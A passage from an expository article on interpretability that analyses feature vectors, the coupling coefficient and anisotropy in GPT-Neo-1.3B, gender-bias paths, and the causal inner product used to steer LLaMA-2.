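where u is perpendicular to y_1. Since x has length s, u always has length √(s² − k²/‖y_1‖²). The allowed activations therefore form a sphere with its centre at k y_1/‖y_1‖². For every u on this sphere, −u is equally likely, so u averages to zero and the average activation is the centre. The average reading of y_2 is the dot product of y_2 with the centre, which is k (y_1·y_2)/‖y_1‖².

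The limits follow from the same picture. Only the part of y_2 perpendicular to y_1, which has length ‖y_2‖ sin θ, affects u·y_2. The reading is furthest from its average when u points directly along or against this part.

For example, let y_1 = (2, 0, 0), y_2 = (1, 1, 0), s = 3 and k = 2. The reading of y_1 is twice the first entry of x, so the first entry must be 1. The squares of the other two entries must then add up to 8. The reading of y_2 is 1 plus the second entry, which can be anything from −2.83 to 2.83 and averages zero. The reading of y_2 can therefore be anything from about −1.83 to 3.83, and its expected value is 1. The theorem gives the same expected value, since C(y_1, y_2) = 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.

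In the other direction, C(y_2, y_1) = 2/2 = 1. One might expect 2, the reciprocal of 0.5, but the readings aren't strictly proportional. A high reading of y_2 may come from the second entry of x, which has no effect on y_1. In general,

C(y_1, y_2) · C(y_2, y_1) = cos² θ,

so the two coefficients are reciprocals only if the vectors lie on the same line. Here cos θ is about 0.71, and both sides equal 0.5.

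The range in this example is much wider than the expected reading, but when there are many dimensions, most activations are far from the limits. The typical distance from the expected reading is the largest possible distance divided by √(d − 1). This is 2.83/√2 = 2 in the example, and in 2,048 dimensions it is about 1/45 of the largest possible distance.

Ignoring the final normalisation, the coefficient for two observables on the same head also applies to the head's contributions to them at a given token. The attention weight multiplies both contributions equally, so it doesn't change their ratio.

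### What if activations have a preferred direction?

Theorem 2 assumes that, once we fix the length of x and the reading of y_1, all remaining directions are equally likely. To see what happens otherwise, suppose we collect many activations, plot the reading of y_2 against the reading of y_1, and fit a line by least squares. If the activations have zero mean and covariance matrix S, the slope of this line is

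y_1^T S y_2 / (y_1^T S y_1).

The numerator is the covariance of the two readings, and the denominator is the variance of the reading of y_1. If the entries all have the same variance and are uncorrelated, S is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it cancels and the slope equals the coupling coefficient.

In the example above, suppose all three entries have variance 1, but the first two have a covariance of 0.5. Then S y_1 = (2, 1, 0), the numerator is 3, and the denominator is 4, so the slope is 0.75 instead of 0.5. The slope is higher because an activation with a high first entry now tends to have a high second entry too, which raises the reading of y_2 further. The correlation between the readings rises from 0.71 to 0.87. If the activations had no preferred direction, this correlation would be the cosine similarity of the vectors.

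A nonzero mean can instead shift the expected reading without changing the slope. Suppose the activations have no preferred direction around a mean of (0, 5, 0). The slope is still 0.5, but readings of y_2 are 5 higher on average, so the expected reading at k = 2 is 6 instead of 1. The coupling coefficient can then predict how the reading of y_2 differs between two inputs, but not its value on either one.

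Real activations depart from the assumption in both ways. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied 21 language models from five families. At the layers they examined most closely, the average cosine between two random activations was between 0.86 and 0.99. In a high-dimensional space with no preferred direction, it would be close to zero. They also counted how many principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by variance) are needed to cover 98% of the variance. Two were enough for Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, while OPT-6.7B needed 3,477, yet all three models had an average cosine of 0.99. A large shared mean can produce such a high cosine even if the activations spread widely around that mean, so we can't tell from the average cosine alone how far the slope will be from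 the coupling coefficient.

Sometimes a single coordinate varies far more than the others. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) reports that one coordinate accounts for 41% of the variance in GPT-2's sentence vectors. Its variance is over 500 times the average of the other 767 coordinates.

Nearly perpendicular feature vectors can give strongly correlated readings when one activation entry varies much more than the others. Suppose y_1 = (1, 0, 0.1) and y_2 = (0, 1, 0.1), whose cosine and coupling coefficient are both about 0.01. If the entries are uncorrelated, the first two have variance 1, and the third has variance 500, then the numerator of the slope is 0.01 × 500 = 5 and the denominator is 1 + 5 = 6. The slope and the correlation are both about 0.83, because the third entry accounts for most of the variation in both readings despite its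 small coefficients. If either vector had a zero there, the third entry wouldn't affect the numerator. The gap between the coupling coefficient and the slope therefore depends on the feature vectors as well as on the model.

### The test on The Pile

Dunefsky and Cohan tested the coupling coefficient on 1,000,111 tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They ran GPT-Neo-1.3B on prompts of at most 128 tokens and, at every token, recorded the readings of the subject-pronoun and object-pronoun vectors for three attention heads. They then fitted a line to predict the object-pronoun reading from the subject-pronoun reading. The r² of the fit is the share of the variation in the object-pronoun reading that the line accounts for. If the activations had no preferred direction, r² would equal the square of the cosine similarity, which is in the last column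 for comparison.

| Head | Cosine | Coupling coefficient | Fitted slope | r² | Cosine squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, head 14 | 0.9882 | 0.7123 | 0.7692 | 0.9567 | 0.977 |
| Layer 15, head 13 | 0.9816 | 0.8011 | 0.8003 | 0.9523 | 0.964 |
| Layer 13, head 11 | 0.9352 | 0.7478 | 0.7632 | 0.8189 | 0.875 |

The slopes are 8% above, 0.1% below and 2% above the coupling coefficients. Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the coefficient is an accurate estimator and that its accuracy increases with cosine similarity. The r² values do increase with the cosine, but the error in the slope is largest for the head with the highest cosine.

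They also compared the two tasks on a pair of longer paths that start at head 6 in layer 6. The vectors had a cosine of 0.9521, and the readings had an r² of 0.8613. They gave no coupling coefficient here because such an early head takes part in many paths, so the norm for one path doesn't reflect the head's total effect.

All four values of r² are below the squared cosine. The lines leave 1.3 to 1.8 times as much variation unexplained as we would expect if activations had no preferred direction. So that assumption doesn't hold exactly for these vectors, although three slopes were close to the prediction.

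The close match is weak evidence for the theorem because the cosines are so high. We can write any y_2 as

y_2 = C(y_1, y_2) y_1 + w,

where w is perpendicular to y_1. If the vectors lie on the same line, w is zero and the slope equals the coupling coefficient for any set of activations, however lopsided. Otherwise, the slope differs from the coefficient only to the extent that the reading of w varies with the reading of y_1. For the three heads, w has 15%, 19% and 35% of the length of y_2, so there was limited room for error.

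When two feature vectors have a high cosine, the slope can be close to the coupling coefficient even if activations depart substantially from what Theorem 2 predicts. For the head in layer 17, the slope is only 0.057 above the coefficient, but w is only 0.110 times as long as y_1. Dividing 0.057 by 0.110 gives about 0.5, so on this text activations moved about half a unit in the direction of w for every unit in the direction of y_1. Theorem 2 predicts no movement in the direction of w on average. If two vectors of equal length had a cosine of 0.5 and their activations behaved in this way, the coupling coefficient would be 0.5 and the slope about 0.93.

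The test could still have failed, because if some directions had 100 times the variance of others, the slope could have differed from the coefficient by as much as 77% even at a cosine of 0.9882. The results rule out an error of that size for these heads. But Dunefsky and Cohan chose the three heads partly for their high cosines, and researchers would need the coefficient most when two tasks are only moderately similar. A better test would include pairs of feature vectors with cosines from 0 to 0.9 and compare each slope with both the coupling coefficient and the version that uses S.

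### When cosine similarity misleads

Most research on the failures of cosine similarity compares learned representations of sentences, users or products, not feature vectors computed from weights. Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 sentence-embedding models, using seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. In ten of the models, the variance was spread fairly evenly across directions, and the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 on average in rank correlation with the labels. In the other nine, a few directions held much of the variance, and the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055. The alternatives that did well use the rank order of the entries or sum the absolute differences between corresponding entries, so one very large entry has less influence.

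To test whether the dominant directions were responsible, Parupudi removed the top ten principal directions from every sentence vector. In the nine affected models, cosine's rank correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%.

This failure doesn't directly apply to feature vectors. A dominant direction makes all sentence vectors look alike, but the cosine between two feature vectors doesn't depend on the activations. That cosine can still be a poor guide to how the readings behave, as in the GPT-2 example above.

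*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that the cosines between embeddings can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The paper studies recommender systems that predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged, but it changes the angles between items. In one case, a rescaling makes every pair of different items perpendicular, so the cosines give no information about which items are similar.

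Steck and colleagues prove this for linear models with one common training objective. Another objective, which penalises large user and item vectors separately, gives unique cosines. The researchers expect similar problems in deep networks but don't prove it. Feature vectors and activations also combine through dot products, so rescaling the coordinates of both could change angles without changing any reading. A transformer's residual stream allows less of this rescaling because normalisation depends on the sum of the squared entries, which changes if we rescale one coordinate.

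A researcher who can run the model on text can measure the correlation between the two readings directly instead of relying on the cosine. This makes the method more dependent on data, but it still needs no labels. However, the correlation gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, which may not matter for the task. In the Qwen3 models, Holmström and colleagues trained probes to tell which of ten languages a text was in. At the layers where a few components dominated, probes that used only those components did no better than chance, while probes that used the remaining directions were 96% to 99% accurate. Two feature vectors could therefore have highly correlated readings because both pick up a dominant direction, even if they respond differently to the language of the text.

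## How well do these feature vectors predict a model's behaviour?

The test on The Pile compared the readings of feature vectors with each other, not with the model's output. Dunefsky and Cohan ran three further kinds of test on GPT-Neo-1.3B to find out whether the vectors predict what the model does. They checked whether the heads with the longest vectors have the largest effects, whether the reading at a person's name predicts which pronoun or occupation the model rates as likely to come next, and whether their vectors do as well as vectors trained on labelled examples.

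### Feature norms and path patching

The pronoun tests use prompts such as "So, Mary really is a great friend, isn't", which should continue with "she", and "This is a present for Mary. Tomorrow, I'm gonna give it to", which should continue with "her". Dunefsky and Cohan wrote three templates for each task and filled them with 200 common names, half traditionally male and half traditionally female.

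They computed the norm of every head's feature vector, running the model once per observable to estimate the normalisation factors. They then measured each head's effect on the logit difference by path patching between prompts with male and female names. The table shows the four heads with the longest vectors, where 18::11 means head 11 in layer 18.

| Head | Norm (she/he) | Effect (she/he) | Norm (her/him) | Effect (her/him) |
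|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18::11 | 237.3 | under 0.584 | 157.0 | under 0.365 |
| 17::14 | 236.2 | 5.004 | 159.2 | 2.949 |
| 13::11 | 186.4 | 3.050 | 145.0 | 1.885 |
| 15::13 | 145.4 | 1.199 | 112.3 | 1.863 |

For both tasks, the last three heads in the table are also the three with the largest effects. The model has 384 heads, and two random sets of four would share at least three heads only about once in 590,000 draws. The norms clearly contain information about which heads matter, but the two tasks aren't independent evidence of this because the same heads have the largest effects in both.

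The norms are a poorer guide to the size of an effect. For "she" and "he", head 15::13's vector is 62% as long as head 17::14's, but its effect is only 24% as large. Head 18::11 has the longest vector, yet its effect is less than an eighth of 17::14's.

Dunefsky and Cohan suggest that the QK circuit may explain this exception, since head 18::11 may give the name almost no attention. Alternatively, the head may attend to the name, but male and female names may differ little along the direction it reads. To tell these explanations apart, one could measure the head's attention weight on the name and compare its readings for the two groups of names.

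### Names, pronouns and occupations

The occupation observable adds the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" and subtracts those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". A typical prompt is "My friend Mary is an excellent". Dunefsky and Cohan ran path patching on a single pair of prompts to find the important paths. These start at the name and go through head 6::6 and then head 9::1, with some passing through the layer 1 MLP first. They continue through various later components, including several MLPs, but their feature vectors at the name were all similar.

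These vectors were also similar to the one for "she" minus "he" on the path 6::6 → 9::1 → 13::11. The cosine was 0.966 for paths starting at head 6::6 and 0.977 for paths starting at the MLP.

To test whether the vectors predict the model's output, Dunefsky and Cohan compared the reading at the name with the final value of the observable in 600 prompts. The r² was 0.88 for occupations and about 0.945 for pronouns, which is high for a reading taken at one token in layer 6 of a 24-layer model. The reading can't reflect any words after the name, so differences between the templates may account for some of the unexplained variation.

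However, a high r² is fairly easy to reach with these prompts, because the names fall into two groups with very different outputs. The average occupation score was −2.9 for male names and 5.0 for female names. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 1.5 logits, a variable that records only whether the name is traditionally male or female would also have an r² of 0.88. For pronouns, the averages were −5.1 and 5.0, and a standard deviation of about 1.2 would be enough for the same variable to reach an r² of 0.945.

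The result therefore shows that the vector separates male from female names, but it may not show much more. A harder test would be to check whether, among female names alone, higher readings go with higher occupation scores. This could also show whether the model uses other things a name suggests, such as age or nationality, which mostly average out when men are compared with women.

The correlation also doesn't show how much this path contributes, because the reading comes from one path while the output comes from the whole model. If several paths carry the gender of the name, a vector from any of them would correlate with the output, even if that path had only a small effect on it.

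Dunefsky and Cohan also searched about a million tokens of The Pile for those with the highest and lowest readings for the occupation vector. The highest were mostly female names, such as "Rita", "Catherine" and "Mary", and the endings of female names, such as "ine" in "Josephine". The lowest were mostly common nouns for men, such as "husband", "brother" and "son", along with "his" and "male". Because the text is natural and nobody chose it to vary by gender, these results suggest that the vector responds to gender in general and not only to the names in the templates, although the extremes are weak evidence about the many tokens in between.

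*Observable Propagation* includes an appendix that lists the same 30 top tokens, with identical scores, for the pronoun and occupation vectors. This is probably a copying error, because two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.966 wouldn't normally give identical scores. The lists therefore can't show whether the two vectors respond to the same words.

### Does a high cosine mean a shared concept?

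Dunefsky and Cohan argue that the high cosine similarity alone was enough to infer that the model uses gender to predict occupations, and they describe the search for top tokens as a "sanity check". But both calculations end with the transposes of the same two matrices, from heads 9::1 and 6::6, and sharing heads can make the vectors for almost any two tasks similar.

This objection follows from the algebra and doesn't come from a published critique. *Observable Propagation* reports no control with unrelated observables.

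The heads alone are unlikely to produce a cosine of 0.966. GPT-Neo-1.3B divides its 2,048 dimensions among 16 heads, so each head compresses an activation to 128 numbers before writing its output. All feature vectors for a given head therefore lie in the same space of at most 128 dimensions. If they were equally likely to point anywhere in that space, their cosines would typically have a magnitude of about 1/√128, or 0.09. This is four times the value for random directions in 2,048 dimensions, but far below 0.966.

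So a low rank isn't enough; the heads would also have to amplify one direction much more than the others. Suppose each of the two vectors is the sum of a part along a common direction and a remainder, and the remainders are perpendicular to each other. If the common part makes up the same share of the squared length in both vectors, the cosine between them equals that share. A cosine of 0.966 would then require the common direction to account for 96.6% of each vector's squared length.

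Two heads in a row can reach this level more easily than one. For example, a head that multiplies the first entry of a vector by 5 and leaves the second unchanged sends the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (5, 1) and (5, −1), which have a cosine of 0.92. A second head with the same matrix sends these to (25, 1) and (25, −1), which have a cosine of 0.997. The effect is weaker if the two heads amplify different directions, as they may in a real model. The singular values of the combined matrix would show how unevenly the path through 6::6 and 9::1 amplifies different directions.

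Preliminary experiments on the same model suggest that passing through a shared head can make two feature vectors much more similar. On the direct path from head 6::6 to the output, the feature vectors for "actress" minus "actor" and "nurse" minus "programmer" had a cosine of −0.06. On paths from 6::6 that both went through head 15::13 and then through different final heads, the cosine was 0.95. This could mean that 15::13 picks out gender for both tasks, or that it would have aligned the feature vectors of almost any two observables. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison with unrelated observables.

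Such a control would take little compute, since it mostly involves multiplying vectors by known weights. One could take a few dozen pairs of tokens unrelated to gender, such as "banana" and "Tuesday", and pull each difference back through 9::1 and 6::6. If the results typically had cosines of about 0.1 with the pronoun vector, the value of 0.966 for occupations would be strong evidence that the two tasks share something. If they typically had cosines of 0.9 or more in magnitude, 0.966 would be weak evidence. Its positive sign would still be slight evidence, because a bottleneck alone could just as easily have given −0.966.

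The control should also compare the vectors' lengths. Suppose a path multiplies the first entry by 50 and leaves the second unchanged. It sends the observable (1, 0) to (50, 0) and the observable (0.2, 1) to (10, 1). The cosine between the resulting vectors is 0.995, but the second is only a fifth as long, so the path affects the second task much less. The vector for an unrelated observable could therefore point in the same direction as the gender vectors but be so short that the path hardly affects that observable. In that case, the length of the occupation vector would be more informative than its direction.

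Even if unrelated observables had high cosines, the model could still be using gender to predict occupations. A path that passes on little except gender can only influence occupations through gender. We would then need to know whether the path substantially affects occupations, and the evidence for that comes from path patching, not the cosine. Path patching found the same heads for both tasks when it could have found different ones, which is a sign of a shared mechanism. But it used only one pair of prompts for occupations, and a pair that differs in the gender of the name can only reveal paths that respond to that difference. Intervening along the occupation vector also changed the model's pronouns, which is more direct evidence of a link than the cosine.

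### Comparison with trained vectors

The last test compares feature vectors computed from the weights with vectors that a regression learned from activations at the same layer. These are the results in the first version of *Observable Propagation*:

| Task | Dataset | Vector from the weights | Trained vector | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" or "he" | 600 prompts | r² = 0.945 | r² = 0.945 | 60 |
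| "Democrat" or "Republican" | 80 politicians | r² = 0.427 | r² = 0.295 | 60 |
| Python or C | 730 pieces of code | AUC = 0.9974 | AUC = 0.9971 | 50 |

In the first two tasks, the vectors are used to predict the model's logit difference from a single activation. The pronoun task uses the activation at the name, and the politician task uses the one at the last token of the name. The political prompts have the form "[NAME] is a", with the names of 40 famous Democrats and 40 famous Republicans from a YouGov ranking.

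In the code task, the vector classifies the text itself. Dunefsky and Cohan average the activations over all 128 tokens of each piece of code and take the dot product with the feature vector. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random piece of Python scores higher than a random piece of C. The AUC of 0.9974 means that only about 26 in 10,000 such pairs are in the wrong order, so "):" and ") {" worked as stand-ins for the two languages.

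Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that their method can match earlier ones and does better when there is little data. For pronouns and code, the table supports the slightly narrower claim that a regression needs 50 or 60 labelled examples to match their method. That difference matters if labels are scarce, but for many tasks 60 examples are easy to collect. The results don't show that the method would beat a regression trained on several hundred examples.

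Regression is also at a disadvantage with only 60 examples, because it has to fit 2,048 coefficients and there are normally infinitely many vectors that fit the training data perfectly. The vector it finds depends on how the researcher penalises large coefficients, so a different penalty could change the number of examples it needs. The published version of *Observable Propagation* adds a comparison with difference-in-means vectors, which are a tougher standard for small datasets because they require only two averages.

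The method had a clear lead only on politics, but that comparison was unfair. Dunefsky and Cohan scored their own vector on all 80 politicians and the regression on only the 20 it hadn't seen in training. With so few test cases, the regression's r² of 0.295 is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.63, and their vector's r² of 0.427 is well inside that range. A fair comparison would score both vectors on the same 20 politicians and repeat this over many random splits.

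An r² of 0.427 is also modest, leaving more than half of the variation in the model's preference between the parties unexplained. The vector describes one head, 15::8, so the rest may come from other heads, MLPs or tokens other than the last one in the name.

The table also doesn't count any data used to choose the heads. Dunefsky and Cohan used head 15::8 for politics and head 16::9 for code, but they don't say how they chose them. If they tried many heads and kept the best, they used labelled examples to choose, and the scores would be somewhat too high. Chance probably can't explain the political result, since the best of 384 readings unrelated to the model's preference would typically reach an r² of only about 0.11 on 80 names. But activations at a politician's name may contain a lot of information about party, in which case many heads could do fairly well whichever observable was used.

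The same problem affects the code task. Python and C differ in so many ways that many directions may separate them, especially after averaging over 128 tokens. Pulling unrelated observables back through head 16::9 would show how much of the AUC depends on choosing "):" and ") {".

The two methods can also get equal scores with different vectors, since a regression can use information that the path ignores. For predicting the output alone, the regression may be just as good and will usually improve with more data. The main advantage of the weight-based vector is its link to a known part of the model, which r² and AUC don't test.

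### Have these results been repeated on other models?

Dunefsky and Cohan ran all their experiments in *Observable Propagation* on GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model from 2021. In an appendix, they argue that the method also applies to Llama 3, a newer family of models from Meta, but they include no experiment. Searches for the method by name turned up no replication by another group and no test on a newer model, although papers that cite it may contain one.

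The algebra for attention heads should carry over to Llama 3, because its heads also have OV matrices. But the weights each model learns determine whether norms would still pick out the important heads and whether the vectors for pronouns and occupations would still be so similar. Dunefsky and Cohan describe the occupational bias as typical of models without further training on human feedback. Modern chat models have had this training, so their occupation scores may depend less on the name.

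## Is a direction that reads a concept also one that writes it?

We use a feature vector by taking its dot product with an activation, whereas researchers add a steering vector to an activation to change what the model does. Both vectors have d entries, where d is the length of the residual stream, so a feature vector can also be used for steering. If a vector reads whether a sentence is about a woman, we can add it to the activation to try to make the model write about one. This often works to some extent, but the vector that reads a concept generally isn't the one that changes only that concept.

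Suppose that two concepts with strengths c and z combine to give an activation with two entries:

x = c(1, 0) + z(1, 1) = (c + z, z).

Here c could be the gender of the person in the text and z the language of the text. The functional (1, −1) reads c, because (c + z) − z = c. To raise c by 1 and leave z unchanged, we have to add (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) raises c by 2 and lowers z by 1, because (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1).

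Many displacements raise the reading of c by exactly 1:

| Vector added | Change in c | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| (0, −1) | +1 | −1 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | +1 | −0.5 |

The functional (1, −1) can't distinguish between these rows. To single out the first, we also need the functional that reads z, (0, 1), and must require that its reading stay the same. The last row is (1, −1) divided by 2. It is the shortest vector that raises the reading of (1, −1) by 1, which is why adding a feature vector is an efficient way to change its own reading. Adding this row still changes the language along with the gender.

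Adding y_1 to an activation raises the reading of y_1 by ‖y_1‖² and the reading of y_2 by y_1·y_2. Dunefsky and Cohan's coupling coefficient is the ratio of these changes. Interpreted as the effect of this intervention, the coefficient requires no assumption about which activations the model produces.

### Two transformation laws

Ignoring normalisation, we could rewrite a model in new coordinates without changing its outputs. We would multiply an activation h by an invertible matrix A, so that h′ = Ah, and undo this in every matrix that reads the activation.

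A displacement v is the difference between two activations, so it transforms as they do, with v′ = Av. A functional w must transform so that its reading stays the same, which means w′·(Ah) = w·h for every h. This requires w′ = A^(−T) w, where A^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of A. Equivalently, pulling w′ back through A gives w.

For example, let A multiply the second entry by 10. The displacement (1, −1) becomes (1, −10), while the functional (1, −1) becomes (1, −0.1). The two lists were identical in the old coordinates, but in the new ones their cosine is about 0.2. If A is a rotation, its inverse transpose is A itself, so the two rules agree and the lists stay identical.

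Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns every functional into a displacement and works in all coordinates is the one that sends everything to zero. In two dimensions, for example, the functional (1, 0) reads the first entry. It stays the same under two changes of coordinates, adding the first entry to the second and doubling the second entry. A rule that depended only on the functional would have to give a displacement that both changes also leave the same. The first change moves any vector whose first entry isn't zero, and the second moves any vector whose second entry isn't zero, so the displacement must be (0, 0).

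An inner product supplies the missing information. Choosing one means choosing a symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues and matching the functional w with the displacement Mw. Using a feature vector directly as a steering vector amounts to choosing the identity matrix for M. This choice is legitimate but needs a reason, because M would no longer be the identity after most changes of coordinates.

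The same question arises for the quantities researchers use to compare vectors. This table is based mainly on an audit by Yao and colleagues, where "rotations" include reflections.

| Quantity | Changes of coordinates that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Reading of a functional on an activation | Any invertible linear map |
| Dimension of a subspace, or of the overlap of two | Any invertible linear map |
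| Cosine between two feature vectors | Rotations and uniform rescaling |
| Coupling coefficient | Rotations and uniform rescaling |
| Norm of a vector, size of a steering intervention | Rotations only |
| Reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder | Rotations only |

By contrast, the slope of one reading against another on real text stays the same under any linear change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix of the activations changes to compensate.

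Some changes of coordinates can be made to a real model without changing what it computes. In the simplest form of attention, we can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix Λ and its key matrix by Λ^(−T), and every attention score stays the same. The cosine between two keys can change completely, so it doesn't depend only on what the model computes. Yao and colleagues apply this argument to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys that have high cosines with others. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Many current models rotate pairs of query and key entries to encode position, which restricts Λ, but the remaining choices of Λ can still change the cosines. None of them affects the residual stream, so this is no objection to comparing feature vectors there.

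One could reply that training produces one set of weights, whose angles and lengths are facts about the model we have. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they ask researchers who want to draw wider conclusions to show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

Yao and colleagues also found papers that use a direction that reads a concept to write it, without explaining why this should work. In some, researchers compare probe weights with steering vectors by cosine similarity, then add both to activations. One method for making models more truthful scales a probe direction to length 1 and multiplies it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. The intervention therefore grows in proportion when all activations are rescaled uniformly, but the method still relies on the ordinary dot product to turn the probe into a displacement.

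### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists call the two kinds of vector filters and patterns. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) discusses linear models that estimate a mental state from many measurements of the brain, called channels. A model's weights are a filter, which extracts a signal from the channels. A pattern lists how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

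Haufe and colleagues' first example uses the same numbers as the one above. One channel contains the signal of interest plus a distractor, such as a heartbeat, and the other contains only the distractor. The best filter is (1, −1), which subtracts the distractor, while the pattern is (1, 0). Anyone who took the filter as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains it. This error could be serious if, as they imagine, a surgeon used the map to decide where to cut.

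A filter can even put more weight on an irrelevant channel than on a relevant one. In their second example, the averages for two conditions are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between them. On its own, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second 0.04. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best linear classifier uses the second channel to cancel noise in the first. Its weights are proportional to (1, 2), and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition.

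Haufe and colleagues give a formula for turning filters into patterns. For a single filter w and data with covariance matrix S, the pattern is

a = S w / (w^T S w).

Each entry of a is the covariance between one channel and the filter's reading, divided by the variance of the reading. In our example, if c and z are uncorrelated, the formula gives (1, 0), whatever their variances.

If c and z are correlated, the pattern no longer writes c alone. Suppose both have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. The pattern is then (1.5, 0.5), which equals (1, 0) + 0.5(1, 1), so adding it raises c by 1 and z by 0.5. For instance, if texts about women in the dataset are more often in French, the pattern for gender will include some of the direction for French. The pattern includes what accompanies the concept in the data, but for steering we may want a vector that leaves everything else unchanged.

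Haufe and colleagues say that filter weights can be interpreted directly only if the channels are uncorrelated, which hardly ever happens in brain recordings. The channels must also have equal variances if the filter and the pattern are to point in the same direction for every w. As we saw, activations in language models are usually far from meeting these conditions.

Training a linear probe and taking a difference in means are two common ways of finding directions in a language model. The probe's weights are a filter. The difference in means is closer to a pattern, because the covariance between an activation and a label with two values is proportional to the difference between the two group averages. We should therefore expect differences in means to steer better than probe weights. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood* (Nguyen and Leng,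 2025) cites an earlier experiment on truthfulness in which they steered better by a significant margin, although one experiment is limited evidence.

### The causal inner product

The pattern formula uses the covariance of activations. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) instead derive a conversion from the model's unembedding matrix. They consider only the final activation, just before the model computes the logits.

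"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For the concept male⇒female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if their values can occur in every combination. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, since a word can't become both French and Russian.

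Each concept can then have two representations.

- The unembedding representation is a direction shared by the differences between the unembedding vectors of all its pairs. "Queen" minus "king" should be parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- The embedding representation is a direction in the space of final activations. It is the difference between two contexts that give the concept different probabilities but agree on every separable concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England".

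The unembedding representation is the pullback of an observable through the unembedding matrix, so it is a feature vector. Park and colleagues prove that its reading, multiplied by a positive number that depends on the pair, gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". The embedding representation is a steering vector. If we write γ_W and γ_Z for the unembedding representations of two separable concepts, and λ_W for the embedding representation of the first, then

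λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

The steering vector has to raise the reading of its own concept and leave the readings of all separable concepts unchanged. These conditions gave us (1, 0) in our example. With enough separable concepts, only one direction meets both conditions.

In practice it's hard to find contexts that differ in exactly one concept, so Park and colleagues compute λ_W from γ_W, which needs only a list of word pairs. For this they need an inner product. Training doesn't provide one, because a change of coordinates can alter the angles while leaving every probability unchanged. They therefore add a requirement: the unembedding representations of separable concepts should be orthogonal. An inner product with this property is a causal inner product, and if M is its matrix, then

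γ_W^T M γ_Z = 0

for all separable W and Z. This equation states that Mγ_W has a reading of zero for concept Z. Mγ_W also has a positive reading for W, because M has positive eigenvalues. So Mγ_W meets both conditions for the steering vector. The map from γ_W to Mγ_W is the Riesz isomorphism, the standard way to use an inner product to match vectors with functionals.

In our example, the functionals for c and z are (1, −1) and (0, 1). They are orthogonal under the inner product defined by the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). M sends (1, −1) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1), which are the two vectors we started with.

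We could find M this way because we knew all the concepts. For a real model, Park and colleagues assume that if we pick a random word from the vocabulary, its value for one concept tells us little about its value for a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Together with orthogonality, this narrows M down to a family with d free numbers, one per dimension. They have no principle for choosing among these and take the simplest member,

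M = Cov(γ)^(−1),

the inverse of the covariance matrix of all unembedding vectors in the vocabulary. Under their assumptions, the choice matters less for steering than it may seem. For each of d separable concepts that together span the space, the free numbers change only the length of the steering vector. They do affect the angles between concepts that aren't separable.

This choice of M amounts to whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the entries of the unembedding vectors uncorrelated, with equal variances. Like Haufe and colleagues' formula, it turns a functional into the same displacement whatever coordinates are used. But the two formulas can give different displacements, because Haufe and colleagues' depends on how activations vary across text, while this one depends on how unembedding vectors vary across the vocabulary.

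Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, including verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and four pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs.

They first checked whether the pairs for a concept point in a common direction by comparing each pair with the average of the others. The pairs were much better aligned than random pairs of words for 26 concepts, with the one exception being thing⇒part, which has pairs such as "bus" and "seats". Most concepts were also nearly orthogonal to each other under the estimated inner product, apart from related groups such as the verb forms and the language pairs.

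The ordinary dot product also did fairly well in LLaMA-2, since most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under it. But frequent⇒infrequent, a contrast between common and rare synonyms, overlapped heavily with many concepts that should be separable from it. In Gemma-2B, the dot product failed to capture the relations between concepts, while the causal inner product still worked. This may be because Gemma uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens.

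To steer the model, Park and colleagues added increasing multiples of Cov(γ)^(−1)γ_W to the final activation. After "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The log-odds of "King" over "king" stayed about the same. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest intervention made "woman" the top prediction and "queen" the second.

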